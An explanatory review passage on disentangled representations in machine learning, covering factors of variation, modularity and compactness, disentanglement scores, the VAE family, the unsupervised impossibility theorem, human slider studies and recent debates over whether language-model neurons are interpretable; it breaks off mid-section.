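# Why disentangled representations matter for AI, and what the evidence shows

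## What a disentangled representation is and what it promises

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a program computes from a raw input, such as an image, so that later programs can use those numbers instead of the pixels. In a disentangled representation, each underlying property of the input has its own place in the list. For example, one number encodes an object's colour and another its size. In an entangled representation, every number mixes several properties. Researchers have worked on the idea since at least the early 1990s. It became a busy research field in the 2010s, after several prominent researchers argued that disentangled representations would let AI systems learn new tasks from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

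### Factors, inputs and codes

Most of the literature starts from a simple model of how data are generated. A factor of variation is an underlying property that differs between data points and helps to produce them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the process in two steps. First, the factors of variation, written z, take random values. Those values then produce the input x, which usually has far more dimensions than z. For example, a camera or a graphics program turns "large, red, square, on the left" into thousands of pixels. The learner has to work backwards from x alone, using an encoder, normally a neural network, to compute the representation r(x).

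Four factors might determine each image in a set of small images showing one object on a black background: shape (1 for a square, −1 for a disc), colour (1 for red, −1 for blue), size (from −2 to 2) and horizontal position (from −2 at the far left to 2 at the far right). One encoder outputs exactly these four numbers. Another outputs four mixtures of them, each equal to half of one of these sums: shape + colour + size + position; shape − colour + size − position; shape + colour − size − position; and shape − colour − size + position. The mixtures are a rotation of the first encoder's four-dimensional code.

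| Image | Disentangled code (shape, colour, size, position) | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Large red square, far left | (1, 1, 2, −2) | (1, 2, 1, −2) |
| The same square in blue | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (0, 3, 0, −1) |
| The red square, moved to the far right | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 0, −1, 0) |

Painting the square blue changes one number in the disentangled code and all four in the rotated code. The rotation still loses no information, and anyone who knows the rotation can recover the colour by taking the first rotated number, subtracting the second, adding the third, subtracting the fourth and halving the result.

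### Four properties

Disentanglement has no single accepted definition, so researchers mostly break it into separate properties. In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) named modularity, compactness and explicitness. Eastwood and Williams (2018) independently arrived at nearly the same criteria, including informativeness, in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*.

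- **Modularity**: each coordinate of the code carries information about at most one factor.
- **Compactness**: one coordinate, or a few, carry each factor.
- **Explicitness**: a simple model, usually a linear one, can read the factor values from the code.
- **Informativeness**: how accurately a model can predict the factor values from the code, however the code arranges them.

A code can be compact without being modular, for example if it packs colour and size into a single number, such as ten times the colour plus the size. It can also be modular without being compact, as when it stores the position in three places. Raw pixels are highly informative, since they determine all four facts about the object, but a linear model has trouble reading the shape from them because any given pixel lights up for both squares and discs.

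The rotated code is neither modular nor compact, but it is fully informative and explicit because each factor is a weighted sum of its coordinates. Given enough labelled images, a linear probe (a linear model trained on the frozen code to predict a factor) would do equally well on both codes, so high probe accuracy is not evidence that a code is disentangled.

Researchers dispute whether compactness belongs on the list. Ridgeway and Mozer thought it doesn't, and gave the example of an object's orientation. Stored as a single number, 359 degrees is far from 1 degree, although the two orientations look almost the same. Storing the sine and cosine of the angle puts them close together but requires a second coordinate. Ridgeway and Mozer also worried that forcing a network towards a minimal code could leave its training stuck in a poor solution. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*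 (2025) still lists compactness, along with modularity and explicitness, as a commonly agreed property.

### Three scores

To measure these properties researchers need data for which they know the true factors. Three scores recur in the experiments.

- The **FactorVAE score**, from Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, holds one factor fixed across a batch of images while the others vary, finds the coordinate that varies least relative to its normal spread, and reports how often that coordinate alone reveals which factor stood still.
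- The **mutual information gap**, or MIG, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, is the difference between how much the best coordinate tells about a factor and how much the runner-up tells, as a share of the factor's total uncertainty, averaged over factors.
- **DCI Disentanglement**, from Eastwood and Williams, trains a predictor for each factor, records how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction, and measures how far each coordinate concentrates on one factor.

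With K factors, MIG is the average over k of [I(r_a; z_k) − I(r_b; z_k)] / H(z_k), where I is mutual information, H is entropy, and r_a and r_b are the coordinates that carry the most and second-most information about factor z_k. If the four factors of the small images vary independently and evenly over their ranges, the disentangled code gets a MIG of 1. The rotated code gets 0, because all four of its coordinates carry the same amount of information about any one factor, and its FactorVAE score drops to chance, one in four.

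Kim and Mnih designed their score to fix a flaw in an older one, which could give a perfect mark to a model that missed a factor. In their example, a model scored 100% on the older score even though it captured horizontal position, vertical position and size but not orientation.

The newer scores do not all measure the same thing. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reports that the FactorVAE and DCI scores mainly track modularity, while MIG mainly tracks compactness. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an enlarged version of their 2019 study, compares two models that look about equally good at separating the factors. The first scored higher on MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second scored higher on DCI Disentanglement (0.94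 against 0.77). Across thousands of models, most of the scores are positively correlated, strongly on some data sets and only mildly on others. A claim that more disentangled codes do better at something is therefore incomplete without the name of the score used. *GDLAM* (2026), a robotics paper, still applies DCI, MIG and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score to codes for robot movements, with seven known factors.

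### How researchers train and test such codes

Most of the codes in this literature come from variants of one model, the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder maps an image x to a Gaussian distribution q(c|x) over possible codes c, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. The mean of the distribution serves as r(x). The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced, maximises E[log p(x|c)] − β · KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c)), averaged over all images. The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The KL term measures how far q(c|x) is from p(c), a fixed Gaussian with independent coordinates. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and a larger β pushes q(c|x) closer to p(c). Kim and Mnih pointed out that the KL term, averaged over the data, equals I(x; c) + KL(q(c) ‖ p(c)), where q(c) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. A large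 β therefore makes the coordinates more independent but also reduces I(x; c), the information the code carries about the image. Their FactorVAE, like the β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues, instead puts the extra penalty only on the total correlation, KL(q(c) ‖ q(c₁)q(c₂)…q(c_d)), which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. On the dSprites images, FactorVAE reached an average score of about 0.82, against 0.73 for the β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. Low total correlation is necessary for separating independent factors but far from sufficient, because a code that doesn't depend on the image at all can also have a total correlation of zero.

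Because the scores require known factors, the standard test sets are mostly artificial. dSprites holds 737,280 black-and-white images of flat shapes, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, and 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. Shapes3D has 480,000 colour images of a solid object in a room, covering every combination of 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 viewing angles, and 10 colours each for floor, wall and object. MPI3D includes real images of a robot arm. Since dSprites and Shapes3D contain every combination, their factors are independent, which is rarely true of real data. Kim and Mnih called their own working definition simplistic because it doesn't allow for factors that correlate or form a hierarchy.

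### The promised benefits

By 2019 the expected advantages lay scattered over many papers. Locatello and colleagues gathered them in the introduction to their study. In terms of the small images, a disentangled representation should:

- hold all the information in the input in a compact and interpretable form, so that a person who wants the colour knows which number to look at;
- stay independent of the task at hand, so that the same code serves a program that sorts by shape and another that sorts by size;
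- help with later tasks when labels are scarce or only partly available, and with transfer from one setting to another;
- let its users integrate out nuisance factors, which affect the input but should not affect the answer, as position does when the question is about shape;
- support interventions, in which someone sets one variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the effects follow;
- answer counterfactual questions, such as what this particular image would have shown had the square been blue.

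Google Research's announcement of the study, *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), describes the hope that a self-driving car or a robot could apply what it knows to new situations if it separated the properties of the objects around it.

Much of the list goes back to *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent. The established goal at the time was invariance, meaning features that do not change with anything irrelevant to the task. They pointed out that it is often impossible to know in advance what will be relevant, and that one set of features may have to serve several tasks with different needs. They concluded that it was safer to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as practical. They also expected different tasks to depend on overlapping subsets of the same factors, so that learning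 one task would help with the next. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) makes the case about labels more concrete. If each factor is a linear function of a few coordinates, a learner can quickly find the coordinates that matter for a new task and ignore the rest.

These were hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues offered evidence that learned representations in general transfer well. For example, representation-learning methods had won two transfer-learning competitions in 2011. But none of this evidence came from comparing disentangled representations with entangled ones.

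The list also draws on research on causality, though less directly than the citations suggest. For the learning benefits, Locatello and colleagues cite *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which compares predicting effects from causes with predicting causes from effects. It does not discuss disentangled codes. Its central assumption is that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. If so, a rule that predicts effects from causes should remain valid when the mix of causes changes, and extra unlabelled inputs cannot improve it. When predicting causes from effects, unlabelled inputs can help, but the rule generally changes with the mix of causes.

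An encoder that recovers shape and colour from pixels works from effect to cause. The 2012 argument therefore gives some reason to expect it to benefit from unlabelled images, but no general reason to expect it to be stable. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on that work, likewise links robustness and easier transfer to the direction from cause to effect. Extending these benefits to disentangled codes requires a further assumption, that a code whose parts mirror the world's separate mechanisms will share their stability. The usual reference for this is *Elements of Causal Inference*, a 2017 textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf. Locatello and colleagues cite it for the learning benefits and, with older works on causal models, for interventions and counterfactuals. They explained the connection in their 2020 version, where they wrote that an intervention on one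 factor should show up in one place in the code.

### The impossibility theorem

In the 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues also proved a theorem about unsupervised learning, which uses inputs x without labels for the factors. Suppose there are at least two factors, and that they are continuous and independent, so that their joint density is a product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which the mixed factors f(z) have the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z (formally, ∂f_i/∂u_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j).

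The problem already appears with two factors, such as size and position, that are independent and each follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Plotted against each other, their values form a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree turn. The rotated coordinates, (size + position)/√2 and (size − position)/√2, are therefore also independent standard Gaussians. One graphics program could draw images from size and position, while another could receive the rotated coordinates, convert them back into size and position, and draw the same images. The two programs would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of unlabelled images could show which program produced them, even though a code that is perfectly disentangled for one is completely entangled for the other.

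With other distributions, a plain rotation would be detectable. Two uniform factors, for instance, fill a square, and a tilted square is easy to spot. The proof therefore stretches each coordinate until it is Gaussian, rotates, and then undoes the stretch. The result resembles one that Hyvärinen and Pajunen published in 1999 for a related problem, recovering independent signals from a nonlinear mixture, and the 2019 paper itself calls it perhaps unsurprising.

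The theorem concerns arbitrary ways of producing data, and it does not apply when the learner has an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that fits the data. Extra information can also make disentanglement possible. Examples include a few factor labels, the order of frames in a video, and the effects of actions, which *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) uses. Some recent theory makes assumptions about how the factors act on the data, whereas older work made them about the probabilities. One case in *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) requires each factor to influence its own separate set of pixels or other measurements, with no finer division possible. Any learned code with the same structure then recovers the true factors, at least locally, up to reordering and relabelling. The small images would not meet this condition because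 colour and size affect the same pixels, but the paper offers others. *Beliefs in feedback* (November 2026) still cites the 2019 result as the barrier to unsupervised disentanglement, and uses data built from known factors.

The experimental results are about as discouraging as the theory. In the 2020 version, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models and found that the choice of training objective explained on average only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The objective and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point of the training run. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they chose settings by one score on one data set and applied them to another data set and another score, the choice was barely better than chance, matching or beating a random pick in 52.7% of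 trials.

### Having a code and obtaining one

None of this affects whether a disentangled code would be useful if we had one. Van Steenkiste and colleagues set out to test usefulness while explicitly assuming that such codes can be obtained, and they left testing that assumption to other work.

Experiments can easily confuse the two questions. Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that higher disentanglement scores reduce the number of labels a later task needs, but they were comparing unsupervised models that did not reliably disentangle anything. In 2020 they cautioned that codes trained with supervision might behave differently. A positive finding can also mislead. A better-trained encoder may hold more information about the image and also earn a higher disentanglement score, so the extra information could explain the result.

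van Steenkiste and colleagues dealt with this by checking that their 360 encoders mostly reconstructed the images well, so that the gains they report on visual reasoning puzzles more plausibly come from how the codes arrange their information. They also gave the reasoning network the true factors directly, which takes the difficulty of learning a code out of the comparison altogether. A stricter control would set the true factors against a rotated copy of them, like the one in the table above, because the two codes hold identical information and differ only in its arrangement.

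## Compact and interpretable codes

The first promised benefit is a compact and interpretable code. The code can be compact because k factors with n values each combine into n^k different inputs, while only n × k factor values have to be stored. Six factors with ten values each give a million inputs from sixty values. The 737,280 images of dSprites come from only 113 (3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32). Ridgeway and Mozer informally described disentangling in the same way, as finding a few factors, with a few values each, that recombine to cover every instance.

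Disentangling shortens the key that a reader needs to interpret a code, though the code itself stays the same length. Picking out one image in a million takes six decimal digits, whether each digit stands for a factor or all six form an arbitrary serial number. Serial numbers require a key with a million entries, while the disentangled code requires sixty, ten for each digit. A rotated code like the one in the previous section also has a short key, but that key is a formula. A reader can't look up what a 1 in the first place means, because many combinations of shape, colour, size and position produce it.

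Sixty entries are enough only if each value has roughly the same effect whatever the other factors are. If the effect depended on one other factor at a time, the key would need 1,500 entries, one for every pair of values from different factors. If it depended on all five other factors at once, the key would again need a million entries.

### One coordinate or several

The counting argument doesn't determine how many coordinates each factor should get. Ridgeway and Mozer agreed that compact codes are easier to interpret but didn't want to require compactness, because a single number represents a rotation angle poorly. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposes a definition that avoids this problem. It starts from the ways the world can change, and these determine the number of coordinates.

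Suppose an object can move sideways on a grid with N positions, reappearing on the left when it leaves on the right, and can also turn on the spot. Moving changes only its position, and turning changes only its angle. The moves, turns and their combinations form a mathematical group, which splits into two subgroups, one for moves and one for turns. A code is disentangled with respect to that split if it divides into two subspaces, such as two sets of coordinates, with moves affecting only one and turns affecting only the other.

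Formally, let the group G = G₁ × … × Gₙ act on the states w of the world, and let f(w) be the code for state w. The definition has two conditions:

- The group must also act on the codes so that f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every transformation g. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the code.
- The space of codes must split into Z₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Zₙ, where only Gᵢ changes the part in Zᵢ.

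Neither condition limits a subspace to one coordinate. The code can therefore represent the angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), and a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1). Because the grid wraps around, its positions also form a circle, so the code can represent position x as (cos 2πx/N, sin 2πx/N). The full code has four numbers for two factors, and each change to the world rotates one pair and leaves the other fixed. Higgins and colleagues call a code linear when every change multiplies it by a matrix, as these rotations do, and they expected an agent to learn the effects of its own actions more efficiently with such a code.

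An existing disentangling model, a variant of the VAE, learned roughly one coordinate per factor from images of a similar world with horizontal position, vertical position and a circular colour scale. It kept the three factors separate but represented each as a line instead of a circle, so positions one step apart across the edge of the grid ended up far apart in the code.

Under this definition, no code can disentangle some factors that look separate, such as rotations about the three axes in space. If an arrow pointing straight up turns 90 degrees about the x axis and then 90 degrees about the y axis, it ends up along the y axis. With the same turns in the opposite order, it ends up along the x axis. Because the order matters, rotations in three dimensions do not split into three independent subgroups. Orientation as a whole therefore gets one subspace, which can still be separate from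 colour.

This flexibility means that a code is disentangled only relative to a chosen split. For example, a code might store position separately from colour but represent position along two diagonal axes. That code is disentangled if position counts as one factor, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position count as two. The mathematics also permits splits that mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues considered those splits unnatural and thought that an agent could discover the natural ones by acting on the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019), a follow-up paper, reached the stronger conclusion stated in its title.

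The definition also doesn't specify a basis, a point that *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) repeats. The subspaces don't have to line up with individual coordinates, so even the rotated code of the small images arguably qualifies, since each factor moves it along its own fixed direction. That may be enough for a program that knows the directions, but a person reading the code one number at a time needs the subspaces to line up with the coordinates.

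### People with sliders

Disentanglement scores compare a code with the true factors without involving people. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people can use the coordinates. Each participant saw a starting image, a target image, and one control, usually a slider, for each coordinate of the starting image's code. Moving a slider changed the image immediately. Participants tried to bring the image to 90% agreement with the target and could skip the question after 30 seconds.

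The main experiment used dSprites and Sinelines, a set of short time series that each combine a straight line with a sine wave. Fifteen online workers per data set answered five questions on each of three models, all with five coordinates. The models were a VAE, a model whose controls were the true factors, and a plain autoencoder, a network that learns only to compress inputs and rebuild them.

| Data set | Model | DCI Disentanglement | Reconstruction error | Questions solved |
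|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 6.5 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 8.1 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 8.9 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.6 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 3.3 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 0.0 | 83% |

The difference between the autoencoder and the true factors is large and statistically clear, but the evidence that the VAE falls between them is weaker. Extra information in the code can't explain the result, because on dSprites people did worst with the model that rebuilt the images most accurately. Ross and colleagues thought lower accuracy might play some part, since a less accurate model could produce a narrower range of images, which would help people who push sliders at random. On Sinelines, however, people did best with the true-factor model, which had no reconstruction error.

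Interviews with a few participants support the idea that understanding accounted for the difference. One participant worked out all five true-factor controls for dSprites on the first question. With the VAE, the same person found that two sliders moved the object diagonally, and resorted to trial and error. A diagonal pair of position coordinates would satisfy the symmetry-based definition of disentanglement if position counts as a single factor, but the participant found it confusing.

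Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional test, in which people looked at sets of example images and guessed whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, but it did not reliably distinguish the models. In one version with Sinelines, people got 81% right with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. They were matching pictures without working out what the coordinates meant. For rotation, accuracy with the true factors fell close to the one in three expected from guessing, because angles near zero and angles near a full turn look almost identical. Ridgeway and Mozer's objection therefore applies to human performance too. Many papers offer rows of images in which one coordinate changes while the others stay fixed as evidence of interpretability, and the results of this test are a reason for caution about that evidence.

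Nobody knows the true factors for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues gave different workers different models and lowered the required agreement to 75%. When the models had five coordinates, workers solved 38% of the questions with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 62% with the β-TCVAE and 73% with a version of the β-TCVAE trained partly on digit labels. These figures leave out workers who solved nothing, so they probably overstate performance with the worst models.

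Labels clearly contributed to the best result. In a separate session, all ten students remarked that they could choose the digit directly in the label-trained model. Several independently gave its other coordinates similar names, such as "thickness" and "rotate", while very few could name any of the autoencoder's coordinates. However, students rated their understanding of the label-trained model at an average of 3.6 out of 5 when it had five coordinates, and 2.4 when it had ten. These averages came from groups of only five students, but Ross and colleagues suspected that a code with a hundred coordinates might exceed human working memory unless only a few mattered at a time.

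Soulos and Isik (2024) found similar results for faces in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*. They trained models without labels to separate properties such as rotation, lighting and hairstyle, and human raters found most of the learned dimensions interpretable. The dimensions also predicted brain activity, measured with fMRI, in people looking at faces.

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared the coordinates of a β-VAE with neurons in a region of the macaque brain that responds to faces. Individual coordinates, for properties such as age or gender, corresponded strongly to individual neurons, more so than in the baseline models. This makes it plausible that brains represent some factors of a face separately in single neurons. The evidence is correlational,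 though, and doesn't show whether this separation helps monkeys recognise faces.

### Large networks nobody trained to disentangle

Most networks in use today have far more than ten coordinates, and their developers did not train them to separate factors. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley dispute the widespread belief that representations get better as networks grow. They propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that ordinary training tends to fracture a representation, so that several redundant pieces compute what one piece could. The pieces also become entangled with pieces of other functions, so behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. A fractured network for the small images might, for instance, recognise red in squares and red in discs by unrelated means, and changing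 how it handles red squares might disturb its estimates of size.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that faults of this kind are largely invisible on ordinary data. Two networks can give the same answers on that data but respond differently when someone intervenes to change one factor.

Evidence from late 2026, which at first seems to point the other way, concerns the neurons of large networks, the units that each compute one number, called an activation. Researchers had mostly stopped trying to interpret neurons directly because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many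 researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, reopened the question. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports that a 2023 OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

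Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to related meanings that branch off as a neuron develops. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last meanings would call the neuron polysemantic. The 90% figure therefore depends on judgements about which meanings count as one function and how weak an activation to include. Cammarata acknowledges this and asks readers to treat the number as a rough indication.

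*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two sceptical reactions from October. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison because it contains few near misses. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges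 and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and on questions about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is part of the tool's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the Gospel's author. The neuron would look polysemantic if judged by its inputs alone. In the cases the authors sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

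### Readable neurons and disentangled factors

A neuron can be easy to interpret without representing a single disentangled factor. If a network had a separate neuron for each of the million inputs in the counting argument, every neuron would have a clear description, such as "large red square, far left". But each would carry information about all six factors, and the network would save no neurons. Cammarata describes some similarly specific neurons, including one for the Titanic, and reports that in image models with more capacity, many neurons for particular kinds of car replace a single car neuron.

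The code for any one input is also long. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so using neurons directly doesn't lengthen the list through lower sparsity. But the list is still far longer than the ten sliders that Ross and colleagues' participants struggled with. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

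Shone and Dunlap found that facts are also spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is compatible with the fractured entangled hypothesis, because a network could handle red in squares and red in discs separately and each neuron involved could still have a clear description. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that interpretability research's focus on single neurons or small groups draws attention away from how the whole is organised. A test for fracture would change one factor, such as colour, across many contexts and check whether the same few neurons respond each time.

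There is some direct evidence that readable neurons are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models' behaviour worked about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. Their practical advantage was that they needed no labels or extra training.

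## One representation for many tasks

Locatello and colleagues also list independence from the task at hand as a property that a disentangled code should have. The encoder computes the code before anyone has chosen a task and keeps every factor, so a model for any later task can use the relevant factors and ignore the rest. A network trained to predict a single label may discard any information that doesn't help predict that label.

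Suppose the first task on the small images is to tell red objects from blue ones. A network trained only for this can reduce every image to one number, 1 for red and −1 for blue, and get every answer right. If the next task is to report the object's horizontal position, a probe on that number can do no better than guess the middle of the range, so someone has to train a new encoder on the pixels. With the four-number disentangled code, the colour task uses the second number, the position task uses the fourth, and the encoder stays as it is.

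Networks trained on one task do lose information in this way. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning*, created ten tasks for each of three data sets by feeding the true factors into random neural networks and using the outputs as targets. They trained some encoders on one task and others on all ten, froze them, then trained decoders to rebuild the images from the codes. On dSprites, the reconstruction error was 36 for the ten-task encoder, 326 for the single-task encoder and 308 for an untrained encoder, so training on one task left less usable information than no training. The three encoders ranked in the same order on Shapes3D and MPI3D.

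The rotated code from the first section would also pass this test, since it is just as informative and explicit. The argument for task independence therefore supports informativeness and, if later tasks rely on simple models, explicitness, but it gives no reason to prefer one number per factor. Any advantage of separate coordinates over a complete but mixed code would have to appear elsewhere, such as in the number of labels a later task needs, which the next section covers.

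### What the cited studies measured

Locatello and colleagues cite two earlier works for task independence, but neither tested disentangled codes. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009), Goodfellow, Le and colleagues wanted to judge learned features without using them in a classifier. They gave each unit of a network the score S = L/G. G is the share of random images on which the unit fires, and they set the unit's threshold so that G was about 1%. To find L, they took the images that excite the unit most, changed them slightly, and measured the share of changed versions on which it still fired. A score of 32 therefore means that the unit fires on about 32% of the changed versions. The changes were shifts and rotations of striped patterns, or steps of up to five frames in a natural video.

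A one-layer autoencoder scored about 26 without regularisation and 32 with the best settings. Adding layers raised the scores modestly for autoencoders and much more for convolutional deep belief networks, which are designed to tolerate small shifts. These networks learned without labels, which is presumably why the paper gets cited for task independence. But invariance works against task independence, because a unit that responds equally at every position carries no information about position. Goodfellow and colleagues interpreted the best settings as forcing the autoencoder to discard some information.

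Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, studied AlexNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Turning the photographs upside down raised its error rate from 43% to 75%. They then looked for a linear map M that would reproduce the effect of the flip inside the network, so that φ(flipped x) ≈ M φ(x) for every image x, where φ(x) is the features at some layer. Correcting the features with this map brought the error back to 43% at the first layer and to 51% at the fifth. This resembles the first condition in the previous section's symmetry-based definition. They did not test the second, that each change should leave the rest of the code unchanged. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the method covers only affine transformations and gives results that are hard to interpret.

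In another experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi used a trained connecting layer to join the early layers of a network trained to recognise scenes to the later layers of AlexNet, which was trained to recognise objects. The combined network's error was 43% when it used only the first layer of the scene network, but 65% when it used the first five. Taking the first five layers from a network trained on ImageNet, as AlexNet was, gave an error of 50%. Early layers thus served both tasks about equally well, while later ones had become specialised. This supports the complaint about single-task training, but it is not evidence that disentangling would solve the problem.

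### Which factors, and for whom

Keeping every factor requires a list of factors chosen before the task is known. Even for the small images, there is more than one possible list. An object's horizontal extent can be described by its centre and width, or by its left and right edges. Each pair can be computed from the other, but if a code has separate coordinates for the centre and width, each edge depends on both coordinates, and vice versa. The edges are more useful for checking whether the object touches the left wall, and the width for sorting objects by size.

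This problem is much worse for photographs. Colour divides into hue, saturation and brightness, a face can be described by any number of measurements, and no code of practical length has a coordinate for each. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, concede that not every problem splits into factors and that a coarser description may sometimes be more suitable. In their view, the richness of the tasks determines the level of detail at which factors can be found. That is reasonable, but it makes the factors depend on the tasks again.

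A second difficulty is the loss of information that Kim and Mnih traced to a large β in the β-VAE. Which factors are lost first depends on how much each one affects the pixels. Roughly, training keeps a factor in the code if it improves reconstruction by more than β times the KL divergence it adds. Getting the colour of a ten-by-ten-pixel square wrong spoils all 100 pixels, while mistaking the square for a disc of the same width spoils only about 21, at the corners. If the bottleneck is tight enough, the code loses shape before colour, even if every later task is about shape.

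*Improving Generalization for Abstract Reasoning Tasks Using Disentangled Feature Representations* (2018) reports that raising β removed detail from reconstructed images of visual puzzles. When β increased from 0.01 to 4, the average squared error rose from about 6 to about 20, and the KL term fell from 120 to 22. Small grey objects were lost first because leaving them out added least to the pixel error, though a puzzle's answer can easily depend on one. Larger and darker objects remained until β was much higher.

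Researchers have tried several repairs. The puzzle study started training with a low β and raised it gradually, so that the code captured most of the visual detail before the pressure to disentangle became strong. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) does roughly the opposite, widening the bottleneck as training goes on. According to Locatello and colleagues, this is meant to let the encoder learn one factor at a time, starting with whichever most reduces the reconstruction error. *Improving the Reconstruction of Disentangled Representation Learners via Multi-Stage Modeling* (2020) trains a β-TCVAE first, then adds a second stage that produces much better images but doesn't give a factor missing from the first stage's code its own coordinate.

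None of these repairs changes the standard for which details count as important. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that the interplay between the data and the reconstruction loss is the main bias in VAEs, and that standard choices disentangle synthetic data by accident. The paper builds a data set on which a given loss works badly, then fixes the problem by changing the loss. Even without labels, a VAE is trained to rebuild pixels, and that task favours some factors over others.

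Self-supervised encoders offer a rival way to serve many tasks. They learn from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it, such as a missing patch of an image or the next word of a text. Their developers don't design them to disentangle anything, but people use them for many different tasks, often with few or no new examples. If broad training is enough, disentanglement may be unnecessary for this benefit. A fair comparison also has to count labels, and is left to the next section.

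### Separated factors from many tasks

The approaches described so far learn a representation first and then use it for tasks. Several researchers have instead started with the tasks and found that training on many at once can itself separate the factors. Vafidis and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a network that receives a series of noisy readings of hidden factors, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. The network has to answer several yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a straight boundary the true factor values lie on.

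In this example, the hidden factors are size and position, and the two questions are whether position is above 0 and whether size plus position is above 1.

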